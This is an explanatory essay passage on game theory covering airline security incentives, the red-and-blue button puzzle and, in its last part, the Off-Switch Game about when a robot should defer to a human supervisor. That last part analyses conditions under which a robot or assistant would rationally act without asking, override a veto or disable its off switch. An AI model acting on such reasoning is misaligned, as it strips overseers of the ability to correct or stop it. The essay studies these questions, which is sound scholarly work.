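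For airlines, the share of the incentive that remains levels off, because with more airlines, each one is less likely to receive a given bag. With very many airlines, the share approaches e^(−*q*). If *q* = 1, so that every unscreened airline is certain to pass on a bomb, the incentive falls by 63%, to 37% of its original size. Heal and Kunreuther (2003), in *You Only Die Once*, give 63% as the share that remains, but their own formula shows that it is the share lost.

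Many other risks lie between these two cases. A fire in a block of flats can spread, but usually not to the whole building. An insurance agent told Heal that a serious fire in his own building would typically destroy one floor, damage two above it with smoke and flames, and damage two below with water from the hoses. A resident deciding whether to install a sprinkler therefore has to consider only a few neighbours, however tall the building is. A company whose divisions can each bankrupt it is closer to the computer network. Heal and Kunreuther give the example of Barings, where a single trader in the Singapore branch destroyed the whole British bank.

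### Tipping

When agents differ, a change by one or a few can lead all the rest to follow. This is called tipping, a term associated with the economist Thomas Schelling. Heal and Kunreuther illustrate it with three airlines. Airlines 1 and 2 each send a bomb to any one other airline with probability 0.05, while Airline 3 does so with probability 0.25. The loss is 1,000. For Airlines 1 and 2, *p* is 0.1 and screening costs 85 each.

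If nobody screens, screening is worth 0.1 × 0.75 × 0.95 × 1,000, or about 71, to airline 1, so it doesn't screen. Airline 2 is in the same position. Persuading one of them to screen would raise the value to the other only to 75. But if airline 3 starts screening, the value to each rises to 95, and both will then screen whatever the other does. (Heal and Kunreuther give 90 rather than 95, because they use a higher chance of transfer at that step.)

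Change can also spread one agent at a time, which Heal and Kunreuther call cascading. If airline 2's screening cost were 97 instead of 85, it would not start screening just because airline 3 did. But airline 1 would, and once both of the others were screening, screening would be worth the full 100 to airline 2, so it would screen too.

A government that wants every airline to screen might therefore need to persuade only a few. Heal and Kunreuther prove that if each agent is equally likely to harm any of the others, the smallest group that can tip the rest consists of the agents that do the most harm to others. Airlines exchange more bags with some partners than with others, so that group is harder to identify. An airline whose screening costs more than *pL* wouldn't screen even if every other airline did.

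The model so far treats bombs like accidents, with fixed probabilities. But terrorists can choose their targets, and if most airlines screen bags, terrorists have reason to turn to those that don't, much as a visible burglar alarm sends burglars next door. This makes screening more worthwhile for the remaining airlines and should make tipping easier.

### Why vaccination works the other way

Vaccination protects other people, just as an airline's screening protects other airlines, but my vaccination is less worthwhile when other people are vaccinated. The difference arises because the two precautions stop different threats. Screening stops bombs in an airline's own bags but leaves it exposed to bombs in its partner's bags. A vaccine stops infections I would catch from other people, so if they are all immune, I have nothing left to guard against.

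Suppose the burden of vaccination, in money and side effects, is 10, the harm from the disease is 100, and an unvaccinated person's chance of catching it is half the share of the population that is unvaccinated. The expected harm from going without the vaccine is then 50 if nobody is vaccinated, well above the burden of vaccination, and falls to zero if everyone else is vaccinated. In equilibrium, 80% are vaccinated, because the two choices are then equally good, and identical people choose differently. Persuading one more person to have the vaccine could lead somebody else to skip it, so it doesn't tip the population towards full vaccination.

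### Do people reach the good equilibrium?

In a laboratory experiment, Hess, Holt and Smith (2007), in *Coordination of strategic responses to security threats*, gave players a game with a high-security equilibrium and a low-security one, like the airlines' game at a cost of 90. Coordination failures were pervasive when everybody chose at the same time. Players did better when they could decide when to move, presumably because those who waited could see that others had already invested.

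They also invested more often, as the model predicts, when the largest single threat to each player was one their own investment would prevent. If *q* falls from 0.2 to 0.15 and the other numbers stay the same, an airline facing a cost of 90 needs to be only 33% confident in its partner rather than 50%.

*Interdependent security experiments* (2010) also found that players rarely coordinated on the efficient equilibrium, in which everyone pays to reduce the risk. They did slightly better in similar coordination games that didn't involve paying to reduce a risk. The difference suggests that uncertain losses make coordination a little harder, but most of the difficulty existed without them.

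Uncertain losses seem to matter more in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. In *Bayesian analysis of deterministic and stochastic prisoner's dilemma games*, Kunreuther, Silvasi and colleagues (2009) compared a standard version, in which each pair of choices led to a fixed payoff, with security games, in which the players' choices changed only the probability of a loss. They varied that probability and whether players could learn their partner's choices. People cooperated much more when the payoffs were certain. In the security games, they reacted to whether they had just suffered a loss as well as to their partner's last choice.

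Reacting to a loss makes sense for a player who can't see what the partner did. An airline that screens its own bags and still loses a plane has learned that its partner doesn't screen. A safe flight is much weaker evidence, and with *q* at 0.2 it raises the airline's confidence that its partner screens from 50% to only about 56%. But if a player can see the partner's choice, a loss adds no information about that choice, and punishing the partner for bad luck can end cooperation that was working.

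Airlines make these decisions through committees and boards, and groups may behave differently from individuals. Gong, Baron and Kunreuther reported in 2009 that groups playing a prisoner's dilemma cooperated less than individuals when the payoffs were certain, as earlier research had found, but more than individuals when losses were a matter of chance. They suggested that people in groups feel more pressure to follow norms and to avoid blame for harming others. If this holds outside the laboratory, experiments on individuals may underestimate how much companies cooperate, although companies, unlike the players, have shareholders.

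### Changing beliefs or changing payoffs

The remedy depends on which problem the airlines have. When screening costs 90, as in the original example, an airline is willing to screen if its partner does, so it needs only a good reason to believe that the partner will. A public commitment might be enough, because each airline would want to keep it as long as the other did. When screening costs 150, the airlines are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each would be 50 better off breaking a promise to screen, so the remedy has to change what they gain or lose by screening.

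**Regulation** can do both. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress required airlines to screen all checked bags for bombs. If screening costs 90, a rule like this works mainly by changing beliefs, because an airline that expects the others to comply has no reason to cheat. If it costs 150, the rule needs inspections and penalties. A fine of more than 10 in the first case, or 70 in the second, makes screening the better choice even for an airline whose partner doesn't screen. Kunreuther and Heal point out that a subsidy of the same size has the same effect, but the government has to pay the subsidy, while no airline has to pay the fine if all of them comply. When one airline's screening can tip others into screening, a subsidy for the first to act may be enough. At a cost of 90, paying one airline slightly more than 10 would lead its partner to screen without a subsidy.

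An industry association could achieve some of the same effect by refusing bags from airlines that don't screen. Its members would then have a reliable sign of who was screening, and airlines that weren't would lose business.

**Liability** for the damage its bags did to a partner that screens would make screening worthwhile for an airline whenever *c* was below (*p* + *q*)*L*, which is 300 in the example. But proving whose bag did the damage is difficult. After Lockerbie this took months of forensic work, and the link to Malta depended on luck. The baggage computer at Frankfurt kept its records for only a limited time, and those for the London flight survived because a programmer, Bogomira Erac, printed them out the next morning.

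Insurance may not persuade airlines to screen if each has its own insurer. An insurer that knows the partner doesn't screen will reduce the premium by only 80, the amount by which screening reduces expected claims, so the airline still won't pay 90 to screen. A single insurer covering both airlines could require both to screen. Its expected claims would then fall from 280 per airline to zero, so it could offer each a discount of more than 90.

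Insurance can also weaken the incentive to screen, since an airline with full cover and a fixed premium has no financial reason to do it. *Self-Protection and Insurance with Interdependencies* (Muermann and Kunreuther, 2008) finds that deductibles, which leave the insured to pay part of any loss, can partly correct underinvestment and make everyone better off.

Another approach is to reward precautions before anything goes wrong. Cohen, He and Liu (2026), in *A Principal-Agent Mean-Field Game Model of Insurance with Risk Interdependence*, analyse an insurer that can't observe its customers' effort but can inspect them imperfectly, for example through an audit of their computer security. The insurer pays only part of each loss, which leaves customers some reason to be careful, and gives them another by offering a discount to those who do well in the inspection. Customers differ in how much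 they dislike risk, how burdensome they find precautions and how accurately the insurer can assess them, and they can refuse the insurance. If their risks are only weakly connected and some technical conditions hold, each contract leads to exactly one equilibrium, so the insurer can predict how customers will respond.

Cohen and colleagues write about cyber-insurance, but the precautions in their model are more like vaccinations than baggage screening. A customer's losses depend on its own effort plus a fraction *x* of everyone else's average effort. Its best total is therefore the same whatever the others do, so if they each add one unit of effort, it cuts its own by *x*. This model may suit a network in which other people's defences stop attacks that mine would otherwise have had to stop, but not one in which an unprotected neighbour makes my own defences pointless. In their numerical examples,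 the insurer earned more by offering customers a choice of two contracts than by offering one, and further contracts added little. However, those contracts maximise the insurer's profit, which may not prevent the most losses.

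## The red and blue buttons: risking your life on what strangers choose

In this puzzle, everyone in the world goes alone into a room and presses a red or a blue button. If more than half press blue, everyone lives. If fewer than half do, only the people who pressed red live. Like the airlines' game when screening cost 90, the puzzle has one equilibrium in which people protect each other and another in which they don't. But here nobody can make a promise or see what anyone else has done, and people who press blue risk their lives on the choices of about eight billion strangers.

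### What people say they would press

Know Your Meme's *Red Button or Blue Button Question* traces the puzzle to a Reddit poll in April 2023. A version with pills, which the poster credited to a 12-year-old, spread on Twitter that August. The writer Tim Urban started a much bigger argument when he posted his own poll in April 2026. YouGov then put Urban's question to about half of a sample of American adults (*Button-Pushing Hypothetical*, 2026). The other half got the same question with yellow instead of blue and purple instead of red.

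| Poll | Votes | Blue (or yellow) | Red (or purple) | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, April 2023 | about 3,700 | 70% | 30% | – |
| Twitter, August 2023 | 68,774 | 64.9% | 35.1% | – |
| X (formerly Twitter), April 2026 | over 95,500 | 57.9% | 42.1% | – |
| YouGov, blue and red | 562 | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| YouGov, yellow and purple | 550 | 62% | 24% | 14% |

(The Reddit row leaves out about 300 people who only wanted to see the results.)

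The respondents to the first three polls were people who happened to see them and chose to answer. YouGov weighted its sample to match the adult citizens of the United States, so its figures are better evidence, but only about Americans. Urban's puzzle includes everyone in the world, even toddlers, who he later clarified would have to choose without help.

A bigger problem is that nobody in these polls could die, so people could say "blue" and sound generous without taking any risk. Pirate Wires' *Which Button Would You Press* (2026) describes one attempt to add a stake. Aella, who runs a small social media site, picked a tenth of its users at random and said she would permanently ban those who pressed blue if blue fell short. The results matched Urban's, but losing an account on a small website is much less serious than dying. In the volunteer's dilemma experiment with €5 or €8 at stake,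 only about a fifth of people in the larger groups paid to help the rest. The two games differ too much to apply that figure to the buttons, but it is a reason not to assume that 60% would press blue if they could die.

The writer at Pirate Wires also asked some chatbots. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5 chose blue, while Grok and Gemini chose red, but this was one informal trial, which is very weak evidence.

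### If you care only about surviving

For someone who cares about nothing but their own survival, the puzzle is easy:

| | Most others press blue | Most others press red |
|---|---|---|
| You press blue | You live | You die |
| You press red | You live | You live |

Red is at least as good as blue in both columns and better in one, which game theorists call weak dominance. No belief about other people can make blue the better choice for this person, although someone certain of a blue majority would have no reason to prefer red either.

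Open Forum's *Them or us?*, by the games scholar Steven Conway, identifies red with the Nash equilibrium. Everyone pressing red is an equilibrium, because anyone who switched to blue would die. But everyone pressing blue is also an equilibrium, because anyone who switched to red would live either way and gain nothing. Nobody dies in either equilibrium, and people die only when some press blue but more press red.

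Defenders of red often redescribe the buttons by saying that red does nothing, while blue kills you unless more than half of the world also presses it. Pirate Wires argues that this description makes it clear that blue pressers endanger themselves for no reason. The outcomes are the same as in Urban's version, so the new description shouldn't change what anyone wants. It could still change what they ought to do, because fewer people would probably press blue after hearing it, which would make pressing blue more dangerous.

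### If you also care about strangers

Most people who press blue hope to save somebody. Whether pressing it is worth the risk depends on how likely one press is to decide the result and how many people it would save if it did.

Suppose *N* other people are pressing, and *N* is even. Your press matters to them only if exactly half of them press blue. In that case, if you press blue, blue has a majority and everybody lives, but if you press red, the *N*/2 people who pressed blue die. A choice that alone decides whether a group reaches its threshold is called pivotal.

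Let *F* be the probability you assign to blue falling short. Let *f* be your probability density for the blue share at one half, which measures how likely you think a very close vote is. If *f* is 2, you think there is about a 2% chance that the share falls in any given one-point band near 50%. The possible shares are 1/*N* apart, so the chance of an exact tie among the others is about *f*/*N*.

Now suppose you value each stranger's life at *w* times your own. Pressing blue saves others an expected

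*w* × (*f*/*N*) × (*N*/2) = *wf*/2

measured in units of your own life, and costs you *F*. Blue is therefore better when

*wf*/2 > *F*

The size of the population cancels out, because doubling it halves your chance of being pivotal but doubles the number of people you would save. Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan (2007), in *Voting as a Rational Choice*, likewise found that for people who care about others, the expected utility of voting hardly depends on the size of the electorate.

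In a small version of the problem, two other people are pressing, and you think it equally likely that neither, one or both will press blue. If neither does, pressing blue kills you. If exactly one does, pressing blue saves that person. Each of these two cases has a probability of one third, so someone who values all lives equally has no reason to prefer either button. With eight billion people and a uniform belief (one that treats every blue share from 0 to 100% as equally likely), pressing blue carries a 50% chance of death and saves half a life on average, so the buttons again tie exactly.

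Other beliefs break the tie:

| Belief about the blue share | Chance that blue falls short (*F*) | Strangers saved on average by your blue press (*f*/2) | Blue is better if *w* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0 to 100% | 50% | 0.50 | 1 |
| Normal, mean 57%, spread 7 points | 16% | 1.73 | 0.09 |
| Normal, mean 40%, spread 5 points | 98% | 0.54 | 1.8 |

The spread is the standard deviation. The second row might describe someone who expects a result close to Urban's poll but knows that polls can be several points out. This person should press blue even if they value a stranger's life at a tenth of their own. The third row might describe someone who expects fear to change a lot of minds. They should press red unless they value strangers considerably more than themselves.

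Someone who is nearly certain that blue will win comfortably has little at stake. If their estimate of the blue share has a mean of 64% and a spread of 2 points, their chance of dying by choosing blue and the expected number of people they would save are both below one billionth.

### Can one press in eight billion matter?

Kreuder (2026), in *Pressing the Button*, says it is nearly statistically impossible for one press to decide the result, though he later adds that the number of lives at stake may make up for this. A long post in the forum thread *To blue or not to blue?* tries to calculate the chance, treating each person as having some fixed probability of pressing red. If these probabilities average exactly 50%, one press has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being decisive. If they average 50.1%, an even split is about 179 standard deviations from the expected result, and the chance is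 effectively zero. The post concludes that your choice does not matter.

The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Even a 1 in 100,000 chance of saving four billion lives would be worth a great deal, because it saves 40,000 people on average. And nobody knows the average to a tenth of a percentage point, so we have to multiply the chance that it lies in the narrow window where one press could decide the outcome by the chance of being pivotal if it does. Both chances are proportional to 1/√*N*, so their product is proportional to 1/*N*, as in the formula above.

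In *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*, Barnett (2020) finds the same mistake in a well-known argument against voting. The philosopher Jason Brennan imagined an election with about 122 million voters, each with a 50.5% chance of supporting the better candidate, whose victory would be worth $33 billion to the public. On his model, one vote for her is worth about $10⁻²⁶⁴⁹, but it would be worth over a million dollars if each voter's chance were exactly 50%. A model that sensitive to half a percentage point is a poor guide. It also implies that a candidate polling at 50.5% is practically certain to get between 50.4% and 50.6% of the vote, but real forecasts miss by far more than that.

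Barnett replaces it with two weak assumptions. The first is that the leading candidate is at least as likely to get exactly half of the vote as any particular smaller share. The second is that if the leader fails to win a majority, there is at least an even chance that the loss is by less than ten points. Eleven of the 12 upsets in US Senate races between 2010 and 2018 were that close. Together, the assumptions imply that the chance of casting the deciding vote is at least 10*u*/*N*, where *u* is the probability of an upset.

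With the buttons, if blue is the favourite, an upset is a red win, so *u* is *F* and *f* is at least 10*F*. Pressing blue then saves at least 5*F* strangers on average and gives the presser a chance *F* of dying, so it is better for anyone who values a stranger's life at more than a fifth of their own. This holds whatever the chance of a red win, because a higher chance raises both the danger and the chance of being pivotal. If red is the favourite, someone who values all lives equally should still press blue as long as blue has more than a one-in-six chance of winning.

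The weak point is the assumption that any upset would be narrow. Past elections show how far polls tend to miss, but nobody has ever held a vote like this one with lives at stake. Suppose you think there is a 60% chance that people would behave much as they do in polls, with blue getting around 62% (a spread of 4 points), and a 40% chance that fear would take over, with blue getting around 30% (a spread of 5). Blue is the favourite, but would lose badly if it lost. Pressing blue then means a 40% chance of death and saves only 0.03 strangers on average, so blue is worth pressing only if you value a stranger's life at least about 12 times as much as your own. Barnett mentions a similar exception for elections, in which one poll puts a candidate at 55%, another at 45%, and you suspect that exactly one of the polls is fraudulent.

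### Where should the belief come from?

So far, we have taken your belief about the blue share as given. Game theorists have long disagreed about where such beliefs should come from. In 1982 the statistician Joseph Kadane and his colleague Patrick Larkey argued that other players' choices are uncertain events like any other. In their view, a player should use whatever evidence and judgement they have to assign a probability to each choice the others might make, and then maximise expected utility. An equilibrium matters to this player only if they have some reason to expect the others to play it.

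The economist John Harsanyi replied that this ignores the most important thing a player may know, which is that the other players are rational too. They are trying to predict you while you try to predict them. He argued that when players know each other to be rational, they should derive their probabilities from a theory of how rational people would play that game, rather than from personal judgement.

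On Kadane and Larkey's view, a sensible person could start from the polls, lower the share expected to press blue because poll respondents faced no real danger, allow for the toddlers, and arrive at an estimate close to the second or third row of the table. Two people could do this carefully, reach different estimates, and both be right to press different buttons.

Harsanyi's approach gives a clear answer if everybody is known to care only about survival, because everyone should then expect red. The answer is less clear if everybody is known to value all lives equally. Red is then best for anyone who is sure the others will press red, but anyone who is sure the others will press blue has no reason to switch from blue. *Red vs blue*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that perfect reasoners who knew each other's goals would find some logical way to coordinate on one colour.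 One such way might be to consider the chance that people press the wrong button by mistake. A few mistakes do no harm when everyone means to press blue, but each mistake kills somebody when everyone means to press red. That would give impartial people a good reason to settle on blue, if they had some way to coordinate.

But the eight billion people in the puzzle include small children, and the adults don't know each other's goals. Harsanyi's argument is about players who know each other to be rational, so it has limited force here, and Kadane and Larkey's advice seems better. However, their advice doesn't help someone who has no idea what other people will do.

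### What a little private information can do

The influential theory of global games uses the game itself to derive what each player believes the others will do. It assumes that each player has slightly inaccurate private information about the payoffs. The economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced the idea in 1993 for games with two players and two options, and Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin applied it to currency crises in 1998.

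Suppose many speculators can each bet against a currency. A bet costs 0.4 and pays 1 if enough of them bet to force a devaluation. If they all know that forcing it takes half of them, there are two equilibria, one in which everybody bets and one in which nobody does. Now suppose that each has only a private estimate of the share required, and that the estimates differ slightly.

A speculator who estimates that the currency will collapse unaided will bet against it whatever the others do, and one who estimates that it would survive even if they all bet will stay out. Speculators with slightly less extreme estimates can predict these choices, which settles their own. Repeating this reasoning from both extremes leads to a single cutoff, and speculators bet only if they estimate that the currency is weaker than that.

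A speculator at the cutoff knows that others will bet if their estimates are more favourable, but has no idea how many of them have such estimates. To this speculator, every share of others betting, from none to all, is equally likely. If success requires a share *t* to bet, the speculator thinks the probability of success is 1 − *t*, so betting is worthwhile if 1 − *t* is above 0.4. Everyone therefore bets when the required share is below 60%. At 50%, there is now only one equilibrium instead of two.

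With two players, the same reasoning selects the option that is better if the other player is equally likely to choose either one. Game theorists call the equilibrium in which both players choose that option risk-dominant. For the two airlines, the equilibrium with screening is risk-dominant if screening costs 85, and the one without screening is risk-dominant if it costs 95. *Playing It Safe* (Pease and Whitmeyer, 2026) shows that the answer can depend on how players feel about risk. In its example, option A pays 16 if the other player also picks A and nothing otherwise, while option B pays 7 if the other picks A and 8 if the other picks B. Against a 50:50 opponent, A pays 8 on average and B pays 7.5, so A is risk-dominant. But if each player's utility is the square root of the money, A's average utility is 2 and B's is about 2.74, so B is risk-dominant.

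For the buttons, a uniform belief puts the dividing line at *w* = 1, so people who can't tell whether they are more or less drawn to blue than everybody else would press blue only if they valued strangers above themselves. This prediction is tentative because the theorems don't carry over directly. They require some players for whom red is best whatever the others do, and some for whom blue is. Caring more about strangers never makes blue worthwhile when everyone else is sure to press red, since there is nobody to save. People who would press blue on principle, whatever they expected, might serve as the players for whom blue is always best. A person's own leaning may also be evidence about what similar people will do, which an evidential decision theorist would take into account.

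### Threshold games with money at stake

The economists Frank Heinemann, Rosemarie Nagel and Peter Ockenfels tested the theory in a 2004 study. Players in groups of 15 repeatedly chose between a safe payment and a risky one, which paid nothing unless enough of the group chose it. The size of the risky payment changed from one decision to the next, and the larger it was, the fewer players had to choose it for it to pay out. In some sessions everyone saw the exact size, and in others each player saw only a slightly inaccurate private estimate.

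Groups settled on a cutoff whether information was private or shared, and the outcome was about as predictable in both cases. The theory of global games predicts a single cutoff when information is private, but allows many outcomes when everybody sees the same number. When everyone saw the number, groups took the risky option more readily than the theory suggests, moving towards the equilibrium that paid everyone best. With private information they were closer to the theory's cutoff. Changing the payments moved behaviour in the direction the theory predicted.

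So people with something to lose can trust strangers enough to pass a threshold, and shared information helps them a little. That is mildly encouraging for blue, especially since Urban's puzzle gives everyone the same facts. But the players could learn from one decision to the next, and those who took the risk stood to earn more. In Urban's puzzle, people choose only once and gain nothing for themselves by pressing blue.

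### The best case for blue

Some people will press blue whatever anyone else does. A toddler may like the colour, and an adult may misread the instructions or refuse on principle to put their own survival first. If 5% of the world pressed blue and everyone else pressed red, 400 million people would die. For everyone to survive, either more than half of people must press blue or every person must press red.

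The people who will certainly press blue also draw in others. In *Red vs blue*, the story of a clan on the eve of a raid, some hotheads will march whatever happens and will die if they march alone. One man joins because his sister is going, others will join for his sake, and so on. If a tenth of the world is certain to press blue, the rest need to supply a blue majority of only 44% among themselves. (People who press at random don't help in this way, because as many of them press red as blue.)

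The presence of toddlers does not settle the choice by itself, though, because a blue press saves half of the world if it is pivotal and no one otherwise, whatever people's reasons for pressing blue. Mistakes matter mainly because they change how likely blue is to win or to come close. They may also affect *w*, because someone might feel little duty to rescue adults who knowingly gambled, and count only those who pressed blue by accident. If these are 5% of the world, they are a tenth of the people a pivotal press would save, so *w* averages 0.1. With a mean of 57% and a spread of 7 points, that is still just enough to favour blue.

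A chance of one in several billion can't be dismissed when it is multiplied by very large stakes. Barnett cites the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that if nuclear engineers ignored every one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe, and many reactors each had many parts carrying such a risk every day, a catastrophe would soon follow.

### The best case for red

Few people value a stranger's life as highly as their own, and pressing blue does only modest good even when the vote is likely to be close. If you think every blue share from 25% to 75% is equally likely, pressing blue gives you a 50% chance of dying and saves one stranger on average. An impartial person should accept that risk, but hardly anyone would, and a parent whose children depend on them has a further reason not to.

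Morality may not require pressing blue either. Kreuder contrasts the buttons with Peter Singer's example of a child drowning in a shallow pond, whom you can save by ruining your shoes. Risking death is a far greater sacrifice, so pressing blue may be admirable but not required (supererogatory). He also considers the charge that pressing red is callous and cynical, and replies in red's defense that courage lies between cowardice and recklessness. Taking a large risk to improve other people's chances only minutely may be reckless. But that depends on the size of the risk and the expected benefit. If you expect 57% of people to press blue, with a spread of 7 points, pressing blue means taking a 16% risk of death to save 1.7 people on average, which is closer to what a brave rescuer might do.

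The case for red is strongest when blue is likely to lose heavily. Pressing blue then saves nobody and adds one more death, and pressing red harms no one. As a commenter on *Red vs blue* points out, even an altruist should press red if they confidently expect a big red majority.

What to urge others to press is a separate question from what to press yourself, because a campaign can move millions of votes. *To blue or not to blue?* sets out the trade-off. Suppose a campaign for blue would persuade 100 million people who would otherwise have pressed red. If blue still loses, those 100 million people die because of the campaign, but if the campaign turns a narrow loss into a win, it saves the nearly four billion who would have pressed blue anyway. It therefore saves lives on average if the chance that it changes the result is more than about a fortieth of the chance that blue still loses. A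 campaign for red that converted 100 million people would save them if red was going to win anyway, but would kill nearly four billion if it turned a narrow blue win into a loss. Someone who would press red when the vote comes could therefore still have good reason to urge everyone else beforehand to press blue.

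## A robot that can act at once or wait for a human with an off switch

People facing the red and blue buttons had to guess what strangers would do, and nobody could stop them from making a mistake. A robot with a human supervisor can ask before it acts. The human may know better than the robot whether the act is a good idea, but may also veto a worthwhile act or allow a harmful one. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this choice to find out when a robot has reason to leave its off switch working. The paper responds to the worry that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't achieve the goal while it is off.

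### Act, switch off or wait

The robot in the game aims to do what the human wants but is unsure what that is. It is considering an act that would be worth *U* to the human, where *U* may be negative. It can act at once, which yields *U*, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also propose the act and wait for the human, who knows *U*, to either allow the act or switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot thinks *U* is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 2. Acting at once is worth 0.5 on average. If the human never makes mistakes, waiting is worth more, 2/3 on average. There is a two-thirds chance that the act is good, in which case the human allows it and it is worth 1 on average. Otherwise the human stops it and the result is 0.

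Now suppose the human decides wrongly with probability *e*, whatever the value of the act. The robot then loses a fraction *e* of that 2/3, and the human also lets through a fraction *e* of the harmful acts, which have a one-third chance of arising and cost 0.5 on average. Waiting is worth

2/3 × (1 − *e*) − 1/6 × *e* = 2/3 − 5*e*/6

This is more than 0.5 only if *e* is below 0.2, so the robot should wait only if it is at least 80% confident that the human will decide correctly.

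If *U* is instead equally likely to be anything from −2 to 1, acting at once is worth −0.5, so a robot on its own would switch itself off. But proposing the act and waiting is worth 1/6 − 5*e*/6, which is positive if *e* is below 0.2.

| | *U* from −1 to 2 | *U* from −2 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, human never wrong | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Wait, human wrong 10% of the time | 0.58 | 0.08 |
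| Wait, human wrong 30% of the time | 0.42 | −0.08 |

In the right-hand column, the robot's confidence in the human makes it reasonable to propose something that would do harm two times in three. The boiler operator raised the pressure for the same reason, and the reasoning has the same weakness here. If the robot expects the human to be wrong 5% of the time, it values the proposal at +0.125. But if the human has stopped paying attention, as inspectors tend to when a colleague is reliable, and is actually wrong 30% of the time, the proposal is worth −0.08.

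### Which mistakes matter?

A human who blocks good acts is a different kind of safeguard from one who approves bad ones. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allowed the two error rates to differ and let the robot have any beliefs about *U*. Let *G* be the chance that the act is good times its average value if it is, and *B* the chance that it is bad times the average harm if it is. If the human blocks good acts with probability *m* and approves bad ones with probability *k*, then

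value of waiting = (1 − *m*)*G* − *kB*

Acting at once is worth *G* − *B*, so waiting is better than acting when *mG* < (1 − *k*)*B*, and better than switching off when *kB* < (1 − *m*)*G*. These comparisons depend on the robot's beliefs only through *G*, *B*, *m* and *k*.

When *U* runs from −1 to 2, *G* is 2/3 and *B* is 1/6. A human who never blocks a good act is worth waiting for even if they approve 90% of the bad ones, because the robot would otherwise carry out all of them. But a human who catches every bad act isn't worth waiting for if they also block more than a quarter of the good ones. When *U* runs from −2 to 1, the robot would otherwise do nothing. A human who catches every bad act is then worth waiting for even if they block 90% of the good ones, but a human who approves every good act isn't if they also approve more than a quarter of the bad ones. So a supervisor's strictness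 is the bigger concern when the robot would otherwise act, and laxness is when it would otherwise do nothing.

Errors also do less damage if people make them mainly when little is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that they do. In their model, the human allows the act with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*U*/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable human. Such a human decides almost at random when *U* is near zero but rarely gets an important decision wrong. With this kind of human, waiting remains the best choice in both examples above until the human is wrong about 28% of the time, rather than 20%.

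Waiting can be the robot's best option only because the human's decision depends on *U*. If the human approved acts at random, waiting would amount to acting some of the time and switching off the rest, which could never be better on average than always choosing the better of the two. The robot would then have no reason to let the human control its off switch.

### A robot that is too sure

The robot has a reason to wait because it is uncertain what the act is worth. If it is certain that the act is worth 1, waiting for a human who blocks 1% of good acts is worth 0.99, so it should act at once. Sometimes this is right, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking a lone toddler to preschool. The car knows what it is supposed to do, the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, and nobody would want the car to offer the toddler an off switch.

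A wrongly certain robot is more worrying. A designer could guard against this by making the robot less certain than its evidence warrants, but that makes it worse at choosing what to do or propose. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Making it more uncertain gave it a stronger reason to wait but reduced the value it produced, and the loss was steeper when the robot had more acts to choose from.

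Even a well-calibrated robot may stop waiting as it learns. If it learns enough about the human's tastes to narrow *U* to between −0.1 and 2, it should wait only for a human who errs less than about 0.25% of the time. The game also assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that with other sources, a robot might have reason to disable the switch, learn what it could elsewhere, and then decide for itself.

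### Good's theorem

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result for a faultless human to Good's theorem that free information never lowers the expected utility of a decision. Asking a faultless human is like the boiler operator's look behind the panel, because what happens next can depend on the answer. When *U* runs from −1 to 2, a faultless human says yes with probability 2/3 and no with probability 1/3. The act is worth 1 on average after a yes and −0.5 after a no. Acting only after a yes gives 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 = 2/3, while acting regardless of the answer gives 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 0.5 = 0.5.

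Torsell (2024) sets out the proof in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. It requires the agent to maximise expected utility and to be certain that, after the observation, it will still do so and will update by conditionalisation, replacing each of its probabilities with the probability given what it has learned. Making the observation must also leave the available acts and their values unchanged. The blog post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives the example of a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography. The reader can learn who the villain is without paying anything, but doing so spoils the novel. For the robot, asking a human usually uses time that has value. In the first example above, asking a faultless human is worthwhile only if the value lost by asking is less than 1/6.

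A stranger exception arises when agents can't tell exactly what they have learned. Ahmed and Salow imagine an unmarked clock whose single hand points to one of 60 positions, and an observer who can see its position only to within one place either way. The observer can bet that the position is even or that it is odd. Either bet costs 60 cents and pays $1 if it wins. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 open. Two of these are even, so the observer bets on "even" and loses. If the hand is at 52, the observer bets on "odd" and loses. An observer who knows in advance that looking will lead to a losing bet should refuse to look. The example depends on a disputed account of perception, since someone who knew exactly which positions the glance had left open could work out where the hand was. A robot that receives a clear yes or no avoids the problem.

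### Listening is not the same as obeying

The analogy with Good's theorem breaks down once the human can be wrong. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, points out that an agent in Good's theorem learns something and then chooses freely, while a robot that waits has to accept the answer. When *U* runs from −1 to 2, the two options compare as follows:

| Human is wrong | Wait and obey | Listen, then choose | Act at once |
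|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 30% | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Listening never does worse than acting at once, as Good's theorem requires. But above 20%, a robot that is free to choose goes ahead even after a veto, because the chance that the veto is a mistake is then more than one in three, and a good act gains twice as much on average as a bad one loses. The theorem can therefore give a robot a reason to hear what people want but no reason to let them stop it.

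Neth adapts an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a digital assistant must decide whether to book its user an expensive hotel. In Neth's version, the assistant estimates that the booking's value is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking a user who always answers correctly is worth 40.5. The assistant does better to book without asking if the chance of a misleading answer is more than about 1.2%. The answer might be misleading because of a bad connection, or because people often misrepresent what they want, even to themselves.

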